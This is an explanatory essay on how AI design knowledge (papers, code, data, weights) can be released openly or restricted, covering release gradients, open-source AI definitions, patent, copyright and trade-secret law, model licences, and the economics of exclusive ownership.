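# Open versus restricted release of AI design knowledge: intellectual property, safety and public scrutiny

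## What is AI design knowledge, and in what degrees can it be released?

AI design knowledge is any information that helps someone build, reproduce or modify an artificial intelligence system. It includes research papers, program code, training methods, data and a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. A developer can publish any of these, share it only with selected people, or keep it secret. The choice matters to inventors who want a return on their work, people who worry about misuse, and outsiders who want to know how a system works.

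Release practice has changed considerably over the past ten years. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) described how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and showed large companies closing or restricting their more powerful models, while most full releases came from small organisations founded on openness. As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and others can use the model only through the developer's service. The best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the leading one trails the closed frontier by about three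 months.

### The kinds of design knowledge

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, starts as an architecture with random weights. The architecture is a plan of how numbers pass through many layers of calculation. Training code then feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The training recipe specifies how large each adjustment is, which data go in and in what order, and which later rounds of training turn a text predictor into an assistant. The developer may also add an agent harness, software that gives the finished model tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out tasks.

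| Kind of knowledge | What it contains | What it lets its holder do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A method in outline | Understand the approach and try it out |
| Paper | Method, experiments, results | Understand the work in detail; attempt to reproduce it |
| Architecture | The layout of the network | Build an untrained copy |
| Code | Programs for training, running and testing | Repeat the procedure; run a model, given its weights |
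| Training recipe | Settings, data mixture, order of stages | Reproduce the training with less trial and error |
| Data | Text, images, human ratings | Audit what went into the model; train another |
| Weights | The learned numbers | Run the model, modify it, study its inner workings |
| Agent harness | Tools, memory, standing instructions | Run a model as an agent; audit or modify the set-up |
| Technical guide | Practical advice on building or running systems | Avoid other people's mistakes |
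| Behaviour specification | How the developer means the system to act | Audit conduct against stated intention |

The boundaries are rough. Training data, for instance, matters both for finding a model's biases and for building a copy of it.

Some of this knowledge shows outsiders what a system is for without showing how to build it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, proposed that developers of very advanced AI might publish the objective function, the part of the code that defines success in training, and withhold the code that does the optimising. The public could then judge whether the goal reflected its values. A published behaviour specification similarly lets the public judge a system's intended behaviour, in plain language, but readers have to trust that the training followed it.

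### What a small team gains from each release

Suppose a company has trained a large language model and five university researchers want to work with it. The company first publishes only a paper. The researchers learn the method and can test its central idea on a small model of their own, but they will probably struggle to match the published results. Krakovna pointed out that a neural network's performance depends on hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training, and that these are hard to tune from a description. Differences between computers also make the results harder to match.

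Then the company publishes its code. The researchers can now read the exact settings, look for bugs and train a small version by the same procedure. They still lack the data and the machines, and they cannot afford to build the full model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

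The weights make the biggest difference to the researchers, because they contain the result of training the researchers could not pay for. With the weights, they can run the model on private data without asking permission, fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples) and study its internal calculations. They could also remove its safeguards.

The remaining obstacle is the cost of hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated it for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory. The Nvidia H100 chips of the time held 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 each. Running the model required at least eight chips, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original two bytes per weight, with the longest inputs the model accepts, it required twelve chips, or $300,000.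 Full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes, which at the same memory and price per chip means about 41 chips and a million dollars.

A team can spend less by renting machines or by fine-tuning only a small part of the model, though the latter loses some performance. It can also use a smaller model trained on a large one's outputs, which in some cases runs on a personal computer. But Solaiman and colleagues rightly insist that a model can be available without being accessible. Even developers run short of machines. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days so that other organisations could host the model themselves. For a team of five researchers,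 the practical benefit of such a release may well be a wider choice of companies to rent the model from.

The training data, the full training code and the engineers' know-how are still missing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without the data and code. Without them, it is also hard to trace a bias back to its origin. The company's engineers remember what they tried and abandoned, and little of that gets into a paper or a code repository.

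### From fully closed to fully open

"Open" and "closed" are therefore poor labels for a whole company. Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A laboratory can be open to different degrees about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He noted that even the most open laboratories of 2016 fell well short of the maximum, which he pictured as always-on webcams and microphones that let outsiders follow research conversations and management meetings. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, the legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma likewise prefer a matrix of separate components to the single spectrum familiar from software.

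For access to the model itself, a single scale is still handy. Solaiman set out a gradient of release with six levels:

- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher but did not let the public use it.
- **Staged release.** The developer widens access in steps. OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners did research on the model.
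- **Hosted access.** People use the model through an application on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- **Access through an API.** An application programming interface lets other people's programs send requests to the model. Researchers can test it systematically and businesses can build on it, while the developer tracks use and can cut a user off. Some developers also allow fine-tuning this way, which Bengio and colleagues count as a level of its own.
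- **Downloadable.** Anyone, or anyone the developer approves, can copy the weights and run them elsewhere.
- **Fully open.** The training data, code and other components are public too.

The gradient combines what a developer releases, when, and to whom. Staged release describes timing, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up downloadable. Requiring users to be approved is a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads. It works badly for downloads, because an approved user can pass the files on. Timetables can also fail. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

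### Open-weight and open-source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published little beyond its weights. The term has a settled meaning in ordinary software, where an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the source code, which is the text programmers edit. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard list of such licences, extended these four freedoms to AI in a 2024 definition. Under that definition, an open-source AI system must come with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

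Few well-known models meet that standard. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of which came from non-profit or research groups. The volunteers failed Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral for missing components, incompatible licences or both.

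The definition requires information about training data but does not always require the data itself. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) objected that it makes no sense to let developers keep training data secret, because the data is how a neural network gets programmed and is therefore its source code. The Open Source Initiative answered that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that a stricter rule would exclude open-source AI from fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data.

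Both have a point, but about different activities. Weights and code are usually enough to change a model's behaviour, but not to check whether its training data contained the answers to a test. For that, a description of the data is a weak substitute for the data itself. "Secret" is still an overstatement, because the definition requires developers to explain fully where their data came from, even when they can't share it, and how they selected, labelled and filtered it.

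White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, avoid some of this quarrel by separating two properties. *Completeness* is how many of a model's components the developer has released, and *openness* is whether each has a licence that permits free use. They list 17 components in three classes:

- **Class III, Open Model,** has the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. A holder can study, modify and redistribute the model but cannot confirm everything its producer claims.
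- **Class II, Open Tooling,** adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data, so that a holder can test the producer's claims and debug.
- **Class I, Open Science,** adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a detailed research paper and snapshots of the weights from during training. Outsiders can then follow the model through its whole development.

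The Open Source Initiative's requirements fall somewhere between Class II and Class I, so a model can qualify for the framework's lowest class without being open-source AI.

Licences cause as much confusion as missing parts. White and colleagues report that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. More than 1,000 researchers built the language model BLOOM in public and released its components, so Solaiman places it at the fully open end of the scale. White and colleagues say it is not open because its licence restricts how people may use it, and the Open Source Initiative thinks it would probably meet its standard if the licence terms were changed. They agree on what BLOOM's makers released but disagree about whether restricting use makes a model less open.

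Governments have begun to agree on terms for the degrees of release. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 group of large economies approved four labels, after three months' work with the Open Source Initiative. "Weights Available AI" means the weights are released with restrictions on use, and "Open Weights AI" means they are released under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and either the data or, where sharing is impossible, information about it. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the weights, the code and all the data. The labels are not binding, and most writers still say "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download.

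### A one-way step

A developer can release a closed design at any time, but nobody can recall one that has been published, whether as weights, code or papers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight release. They are not opposed to openness, since one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own models. A hosting site can take a file down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer also loses most of its means of monitoring or correcting how people use the model once the weights are out.

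This gives a developer who is unsure some reason to wait, since waiting keeps both options open. That reason is weakened because secrets leak and delay deprives everyone who would have put the design to good use. The permanence of release also protects users. In June 2026 the US government barred non-Americans from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to suspend them for all customers (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). A hospital or ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept its model.

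### Ownership, misuse and checking

Disputes about release often conflate three questions: who owns a design, who could misuse it, and who can check it. Meta's Llama models show how the answers can differ. Meta publishes the weights but keeps the right to set terms for their use. Those terms forbid military use, yet Özcan and colleagues note that Llama models allegedly served Chinese military purposes, which suggests that Meta has little power to prevent misuse. Outside researchers can run and probe the models but cannot inspect the training data, so they can check only part of the design.

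All three answers are different for a behaviour specification. A company that publishes one can keep its copyright in the text, attackers learn little from it about how to build anything, and the public gains a standard for judging the system. An argument that succeeds on one question may therefore be irrelevant to another. For example, a company's right to keep its training recipe secret does not show that secrecy is safe. Nor does the danger of publishing weights justify hiding the results of safety tests.

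## What can patents, copyright and trade secrets protect in an AI system?

No single legal right covers a whole AI system. The United States has no statute on who owns AI designs, so lawyers consider how each component can be protected. The law firm Sidley Austin takes this approach in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners.

The rights that matter most are patents, copyright and trade secrets. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it independently, generally for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the inventor must publish how it works. Copyright stops people from copying a text, picture or program, but they can still write their own version. It requires no publication and lasts for decades. In the US, a work by a company's employees is protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from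 creation, whichever ends first. Trade secret law stops people from taking or using confidential information by improper means, such as theft or breaking a promise to keep it secret. This protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

The table gives the position in US law, mostly following Chambers. The last column assumes that the owner has kept the component confidential.

| Component | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
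|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, if it is new and improves how models work | No, only the written account of it | Yes |
| Architecture | Possibly, as part of a system or method | No, only diagrams and documents | Yes |
| Code | Only through the method it carries out | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Training data | No | Thin protection for an original selection | Yes |
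| Prompts | Unlikely | Possibly, if long and original | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No | Only the written notes | Yes |
| Behaviour specification | No | Yes, for the wording | Yes, until publication |

### Which AI inventions qualify for a patent

US patent law covers new and useful processes and machines, but the courts exclude abstract ideas. This exclusion complicates patenting AI, much of which is mathematics. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, judges have applied a two-step test. They first ask whether the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers, amount to an abstract idea. If so, they look for an "inventive concept" that makes the patent significantly more than a patent on the idea itself.

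The Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* in April 2025. Recentive later attached the opinion to its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The company owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations show which games. One claim described collecting data such as ticket prices and venue availability, training a model on past events, generating a schedule optimized for a chosen goal such as attendance, and updating the schedule when conditions changed. The patents allowed for "any suitable machine learning technique", and Recentive conceded that it had not invented a better one.

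The judges held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent. Repeated training and updating did not make Recentive's software eligible, because all machine learning involves them. Being faster than human schedulers did not make it eligible either.

Recentive Analytics objected that much of the inventive work in machine learning is fitting a technique to a new problem, by choosing the data and deciding how much weight each feature gets. It argued that a separate eligibility barrier is unnecessary because the patent office can already refuse claims that are old or obvious. The company also warned that inventors who can't get patents will keep their methods secret, and cited a statement by IBM that uncertainty would push it toward secrecy. Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning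 Applications*, also thought the ruling might lead businesses to consider secrecy. The petition also warned about China, citing one count in which China granted more than twice as many AI and machine learning patents as the US in 2023.

The public would have learned very little from these patents, though the warning about secrecy is plausible in general. A reader learned that machine learning could schedule events, but not how to make it do so well. The judges made much the same point when they described a patent as a bargain in which the inventor gets exclusivity in exchange for disclosing a real advance.

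The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) on 8 December 2025. The Federal Circuit then went further in *Dental Monitoring v. Align* on 7 July 2026, though that ruling does not bind later panels. The patents covered using a neural network to judge from photographs how well a patient's dental aligner fits. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled images, but the judges treated that as ordinary machine learning too. According to Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*, listing well-known networks from companies such as Google and Microsoft as suitable had weakened the case for the patents.

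Better training methods have done well at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). In *Ex parte Desjardins*, in September 2025, an appeals panel there considered a method from DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* identifies John Squires, the office's new director, as the author of the decision. The method addresses "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns a second task loses its ability at the first. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recent PTAB re-hearing decision on foundational machine learning AI invention* sets out the steps. After the network has learned task A, the method estimates how important each weight is to that task. It then trains the same network on task B, with a penalty for changing the weights that matter to A. A simple formula of this kind, which the training tries to make as small as possible,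 is:

error on task B + λ × Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢᴬ is its value after task A, ωᵢ is its estimated importance to task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lets unimportant weights change freely, but an important weight can change only if that greatly reduces the error on task B.

The panel agreed that this was mathematics but found the claims eligible because they improved how the model worked. In the memorandum *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025), the deputy commissioner for patents, added the decision to the manual that examiners follow and told them not to dismiss technical details by describing a claim too generally. Two months after *Desjardins*, another panel accepted a method of retraining a deployed model as its data drift, according to JD Supra's *The Recent Expansion of Patent Eligibility for AI Inventions Before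 the USPTO*. Eligible claims can still be rejected on other grounds. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points out that the *Desjardins* panel left in place a separate finding that DeepMind's claims were obvious.

Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, contrast an increasingly permissive patent office with a strict Federal Circuit. This gap matters because courts can strike down patents that the office has granted. But it is narrower for training methods than for new uses of existing models, because the *Recentive* judges expressly left open the possibility that improvements to machine learning itself could be patented.

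The European Patent Office (EPO) refuses patents on algorithms and programs as such but allows patents on their use to solve a technical problem. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), gives the example of a neural network in a heart monitor that detects irregular heartbeats. Such an application could be patented in Europe without any advance in machine learning, if it is new and inventive. In the US, the reasoning in *Dental Monitoring* would count against it.

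### How much a patent must reveal

US patent law imposes two disclosure duties. The *written description* must show that the inventor possessed the invention. *Enablement* requires enough detail for a skilled person to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Neither duty requires the inventor to publish everything. Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the Undisclosable* compares two 2021 rulings on written description by the USPTO's appeal board, which show roughly how much an inventor must disclose.

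In *Ex parte Kirti*, the applicants claimed models that sorted users into groups. They had disclosed the type of model, how to train it, the inputs and the desired outputs, but no specific algorithm. The board accepted this because a skilled person could pick a standard model and train it by well-known methods. In *Ex parte Allen*, the claimed system read patients' records and used scores to decide which drugs to remove from a medication list. The applicants had not explained how the system produced the scores, or how to weight and compare them. They had written that an expert might specify the weights or machine learning might find them. The board rejected the claims because the scoring was what the applicants said they had invented.

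An inventor can describe standard parts briefly but has to explain the new part. The enablement requirement may require more. In *Ex parte Lev* (2024), the applicants used a well-known pair of competing networks to detect anomalies, and argued that they had to explain only their new way of handling the data. The board disagreed. The examiner had listed 18 missing details, including the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces), the layout of the network and any analysis of whether training would settle on a stable result. O'Melveny (2024) reports that in a 2023 case about machine learning for "augmented telepathic data", the Federal Circuit called the disclosure little more than a "research assignment".

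Even a patent that passes these tests leaves out much of what a company knows. Chambers notes that applicants do not have to deposit their training data. The USPTO also does not normally require a description good enough to make a commercially viable product. Someone who reads a patent on a training method should therefore be able to make the method work, but probably not at the scale or quality its owner achieves.

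The European Patent Office (EPO) asks for more detail about training data. *Examining U.S. and Europe Patent Disclosure for AI Inventions* (Bhattacharyya, Distefano and colleagues, 2023) describes an application for a neural network that estimated blood pressure in the aorta from a measurement elsewhere in the body. The applicants wrote that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes and states of health, but gave no examples or further detail. The EPO's appeal board refused the patent in 2020 because nobody could reproduce the trained network. In 2022 the board rejected another application, partly because it did not state the minimum number of patients needed for training, and called the disclosure "more like an invitation to a research program". Applicants in Europe can still keep the dataset private if they describe it well enough for others to repeat the training.

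### What copyright covers

Copyright most clearly protects code that people write, including the machine-readable version that a compiler makes from it. It can also protect documentation and diagrams. But it does not cover ideas, procedures or methods of operation, and a model's architecture counts as an idea. A competitor may study how a program behaves and write new code that does the same job. WIPO adds that the competitor then has copyright in the new code.

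The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach to software in its 2012 *SAS Institute* ruling. The French law firm Dreyfus concludes that copyright may protect the code behind a model but not its functions or statistical principles.

Model weights are harder to classify. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably does not cover them, mainly because no human author wrote them. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who asks an artist for a picture but does not decide how each part of it looks. Developers similarly choose the data and the training procedure, while an algorithm sets the billions of weights. Henderson and Lemley add that weights are functional, like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright excludes procedures.

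Courts protect compiled software even though, like model weights, it is a string of numbers nobody can read. Henderson and Lemley argue that the two differ because a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any such text. This seems right for most of what a model learns, but no American court has settled the matter, and it also remains uncertain in Europe.

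A developer might instead claim that weights are a compilation of the training data, but most of that data belongs to other people. The claim would also be risky for a company facing lawsuits from authors, because it would support their argument that models contain copies or adaptations of their work.

Chambers reports the Copyright Office's view that short, purely functional prompts are unlikely to qualify for copyright, while longer system prompts, which give a model its standing instructions, may. If its agent's instructions qualified, a company could object to a rival copying them word for word, but it could not use copyright to stop the rival from putting the same technique in different words.

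US copyright protects only the original selection or arrangement of a dataset, not the facts in it. The EU also has a database right, which for 15 years protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data. Dreyfus argues that this right generally does not extend to a trained model, because a model is not an organised collection of items that a user can look up one by one. A European developer may therefore have a right in its training set but no copyright or database right in the weights trained on it.

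### Why trade secrecy suits AI

Trade secret law covers most of what patents and copyright leave unprotected. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and most states' laws, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive sets similar conditions. Weights, data mixtures and training recipes can qualify without registration or a human author.

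Trade secret law can also protect failed experiments. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 ways to stabilise a large training run and only one works. A patent might reveal the method that worked, but the laboratory can keep the 19 failures secret indefinitely. Knowing about them would be worth money to a competitor, who could otherwise waste months on the same methods.

The main weakness of trade secrets is that they do not protect against independent discovery or reverse engineering. A rival that finds the same training recipe on its own may use and publish it. The EU directive also treats independent discovery as lawful, and it allows others to take apart a product the owner has put on the market, unless a valid contract forbids it.

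Secrecy also takes work. Chambers mentions tiered access, encryption, staff training and monitoring for attempts to extract a model or its prompts. An owner who sues has to identify the secret, and Lerner and colleagues warn that courts generally do not accept labels such as "machine learning" or "proprietary software" without specifics. Developers therefore need an internal record of what they know, even if they never intend to publish it.

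An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, whereas publishing a trade secret ends its protection. Many companies patent selected improvements and keep the rest confidential. But trade secrecy covers much more of what makes an AI system valuable than patents do, so the law gives developers a commercial reason to hide even details that would be harmless to publish.

A company can show its weights or training records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection. The difficulty arises when the auditor wants to publish enough detail for others to check the findings.

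### What binds someone who downloads a model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up their secrecy but can still keep the training recipe confidential. To keep some control over how people use the weights, it has to rely on a licence. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, describes the restrictions that custom licences for open-weight models may contain. Some licences limit commercial use or the volume of use, and some require users to display the developer's branding. They may also forbid harmful uses, or the use of the model or its outputs to train a competing model.

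*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85% had an explicit licence, a far higher share than White and colleagues reported across the site. But 61.4% used permissive open-source licences, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy in the licence or mentioned in the model's documentation.

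A model's licence and its usage policy can also conflict. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. The models' documentation does not mention the policy, and most of the models carry the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Chae and colleagues argue that such a permissive licence legally rules out the policy's restrictions.

Custom licences avoid that contradiction, but copyright may not protect the weights, which is a more basic problem. An ordinary software licence works because copying a program without permission infringes copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions and can bring a copyright claim against anyone who breaks them. If there is no copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and breaking the conditions does not infringe copyright.

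The developer can fall back on contract law, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, anyone downloading Llama from Meta's official repository had to click to accept the terms. If one person does this and then posts the files elsewhere without any terms, a second person who downloads them has made no agreement with Meta. The first person may have broken a contract, but suing them does not recover the files.

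Courts may not enforce the contract even against the person who agreed to it. Some have refused to enforce terms that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, because federal copyright law overrides them. Terms that forbid building competing models could also violate competition law. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to other software.

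Developers' actions up to 2024 suggest that they knew their position was weak. When copies of Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites but eventually gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of abuse. When people used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of the websites involved.

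Henderson and Lemley think courts should often refuse to enforce such terms, because private rules can deter honest research and suppress competition. The image company Midjourney, for instance, threatened to "come find" users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, while researchers were testing whether its model reproduced protected works. It dropped the threat after the researchers complained. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to prohibit. They admit that developers would then have fewer means of preventing harm.

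That loss is probably small, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to obey a licence. Open-weight licences have more influence on established companies, including cautious competitors. Cooley tells its clients to treat the licence as the first legal issue when they choose an open-weight model, and a large business may well comply with a legally doubtful restriction to avoid a lawsuit. Custom licences that forbid harmful uses can still state what a developer expects, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that they cannot govern later harms on their own.

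### One training method, three choices

Suppose a laboratory discovers a way to order its training data that gives the same performance with 30% less computation. A training run that would have cost $100 million now costs $70 million. The laboratory can patent the method, keep it secret, or publish it so that nobody can patent it.

A developer that wants a patent should file before it publishes anything, because Europe generally refuses patents on inventions that are already public. An improvement to training, such as a way of ordering the data that makes training cheaper, has a good chance of being eligible if it is new and not obvious. The application has to explain how to order the data and why this lowers the cost, but it can leave out the dataset and the weights.

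Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing. That is a long time in AI, and rivals may have found the method themselves by then. If the patent is granted, they will still need a licence to use the method in the countries it covers. But training happens inside a company's own data centres, so the patent holder may never find out who is using the method.

The public gets a permanent description of the method, and anyone may use the method once the patent expires. A safety auditor can study the description for possible side effects. For example, if the method moves examples of dangerous requests to an early stage of training, the model might learn to refuse them less reliably. Repeating the training to test this could formally require the patent owner's permission in the US, where the exception for experiments is very narrow. Many European countries allow experiments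 on the invention itself. The auditor cannot learn from the patent whether the laboratory used the method in any particular model.

If the laboratory keeps the method secret, it does not have to wait for a patent examiner or explain the method. Rivals may guess from its lower prices that it has found a saving, but neither they nor the public learn how. An auditor can examine the method only if the laboratory agrees or a law requires it, and will probably have to keep the details confidential.

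The laboratory also takes a risk, because a competitor that discovers the method independently can use it and might patent it. US law gives a limited defence to a company that was using the method commercially at least a year earlier, but the company has to prove this from its own records.

The remaining choice is *defensive publication*, in which the laboratory describes the method publicly. The description becomes prior art, the existing knowledge against which examiners judge whether an invention is new. The laboratory gives up exclusivity but makes it much harder for a rival to patent the method and charge for its use. However, publication does not defeat a patent application that someone else filed earlier, and others can still patent improvements that were not obvious from it. A vague announcement may not block much either, because a publication generally shows that an invention was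 already known only if it would enable a skilled person to carry it out.

Rivals can use the published method immediately, and the laboratory keeps only its head start. University researchers can try the method on small models, and an auditor can test whether the new order affects refusals and publish the results. However, a defensive publication needs only enough detail to establish the method as prior art, so the laboratory can withhold its code, data and failed experiments. An auditor who wants to know how the laboratory trained its largest model will still have to ask for the records.

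## Does exclusive ownership speed up or slow down AI research?

Patents and trade secrets let a laboratory keep rivals from using what it has invented. Economists usually defend this exclusivity by arguing that people would invent less without it. Critics reply that exclusivity also slows invention, because researchers cannot build on work they are not allowed to see or use.

### The argument for exclusivity

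A training method may take years to find, but a competitor who learns of it can copy it in weeks. The competitor has no research costs to recover, so it can charge less than the inventor. The inventor then has to match that price and may never recover its research costs. A company that expects this will spend less on research. Exclusivity lets the inventor charge more for a while and recover those costs. Bostrom traces this reasoning to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow.

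Google's researchers developed the transformer while the company was publishing freely, so the prospect of being copied had not stopped Google from paying for the work. They published the architecture in 2017, and OpenAI later used it for its GPT models. Google's investors then worried that the company had given up its early lead to OpenAI and others, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

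### The argument against it

Any number of people can use an algorithm at once without using it up. Once it exists, keeping someone from using it saves almost nothing and wastes whatever that person would have done with it.

Secrecy also makes rivals repeat each other's work. If a laboratory tries 19 ways of stabilising a training run that fail and doesn't publish them, four rivals working through the same list could run 76 failed experiments between them that publication could have prevented.

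Patents avoid some of this because the inventor has to publish, but they create other problems. A product may depend on many overlapping patents, which economists call a patent thicket. If a model used ten patented methods and each owner charged 5% of its revenue, licence fees would take half. The developer would also have to find and negotiate with all ten owners. Bostrom lists removing such obstacles as one way openness could speed up research.

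### Static and dynamic efficiency

The two arguments are about different kinds of efficiency. *Static efficiency* means making the best use of what already exists, which usually requires letting everyone have it cheaply. *Dynamic efficiency* means producing new inventions at a good rate.

The incentive to develop a method can conflict with its wide use, as a made-up example shows. A large AI company could develop a cheaper training method for $60 million. The method would save five large companies, including the inventor, $20 million each, and ten small companies $3 million each. If the inventor owns the method and has to charge everyone the same licence fee, it earns the most by charging about $20 million. The other four large companies pay, and the small ones go without.

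| Arrangement | Companies using the method | Total savings | Savings minus research cost | Inventor's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor sells licences | 5 | $100 million | $40 million | $40 million profit |
| Free to everyone | 15 | $130 million | $70 million | $40 million loss |
| Nobody develops it | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the method exists, making it free is better because the ten small companies save another $30 million. But if the company knows in advance that it will have to give the method away, it will not spend $60 million to save itself $20 million, and the result is the one in the last row.

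The result depends on the numbers. If the research cost only $15 million, the company would do it for its own benefit even without exclusive rights, and exclusivity would only shut out small companies. Exclusivity can also fund research without shutting them out if the inventor can charge them less. Trade secrets can make access worse, since an owner who fears leaks may not license the method to anyone.

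Bostrom points out that openness could leave people better off even if it slowed progress slightly, because more of them would be using existing AI. A large slowdown would probably outweigh that benefit, especially over a long period.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. This is some evidence of how much static efficiency is at stake.

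### Why companies give designs away

Companies publish a good deal that they could have kept secret, often for commercial reasons.

Inventors can profit from a published method without owning it exclusively, partly because copying takes time. Competitors have to understand the method, adapt it to their own systems and test it, while the inventor is already using it. Bostrom adds that the inventor can also profit from being the first to know that something has become possible.

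A company may also sell something that becomes more valuable when the design is free. Nvidia sells chips and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so both can gain when more people run AI models, whoever made them. Bostrom compares this to a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and still profits from its own deposits even if other mines copy the technique. The strategy can hurt the company if the free design reduces demand for its product. Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, and Björkegren notes that commentators blamed R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier.

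Doing research also keeps a company's staff able to understand and use other people's discoveries, an ability economists call *absorptive capacity*. This explains why a company would keep doing research even if it could not own the results, though not why it would publish them.

Recruitment gives a company a reason to publish its research. Researchers build their reputations through papers and conference talks, and Bostrom thought the most capable young researchers had the most to gain from showing what they could do. A laboratory that wants to hire them has to let them publish, although it can still patent their work. Some people are now trying to use researchers' preference for publishing to draw them away from large companies. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging AI researchers not to work for Big Tech and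 encouraging academics to publish more openly.

### A rule for everyone and one laboratory's choice

A law or custom that makes every developer share its discoveries affects progress differently from one laboratory's decision to publish. Under such a rule, each company can use its rivals' discoveries but can no longer profit from exclusive use of its own. Bostrom concluded that the overall effect could be faster or slower progress, depending on the kind of openness and the circumstances.

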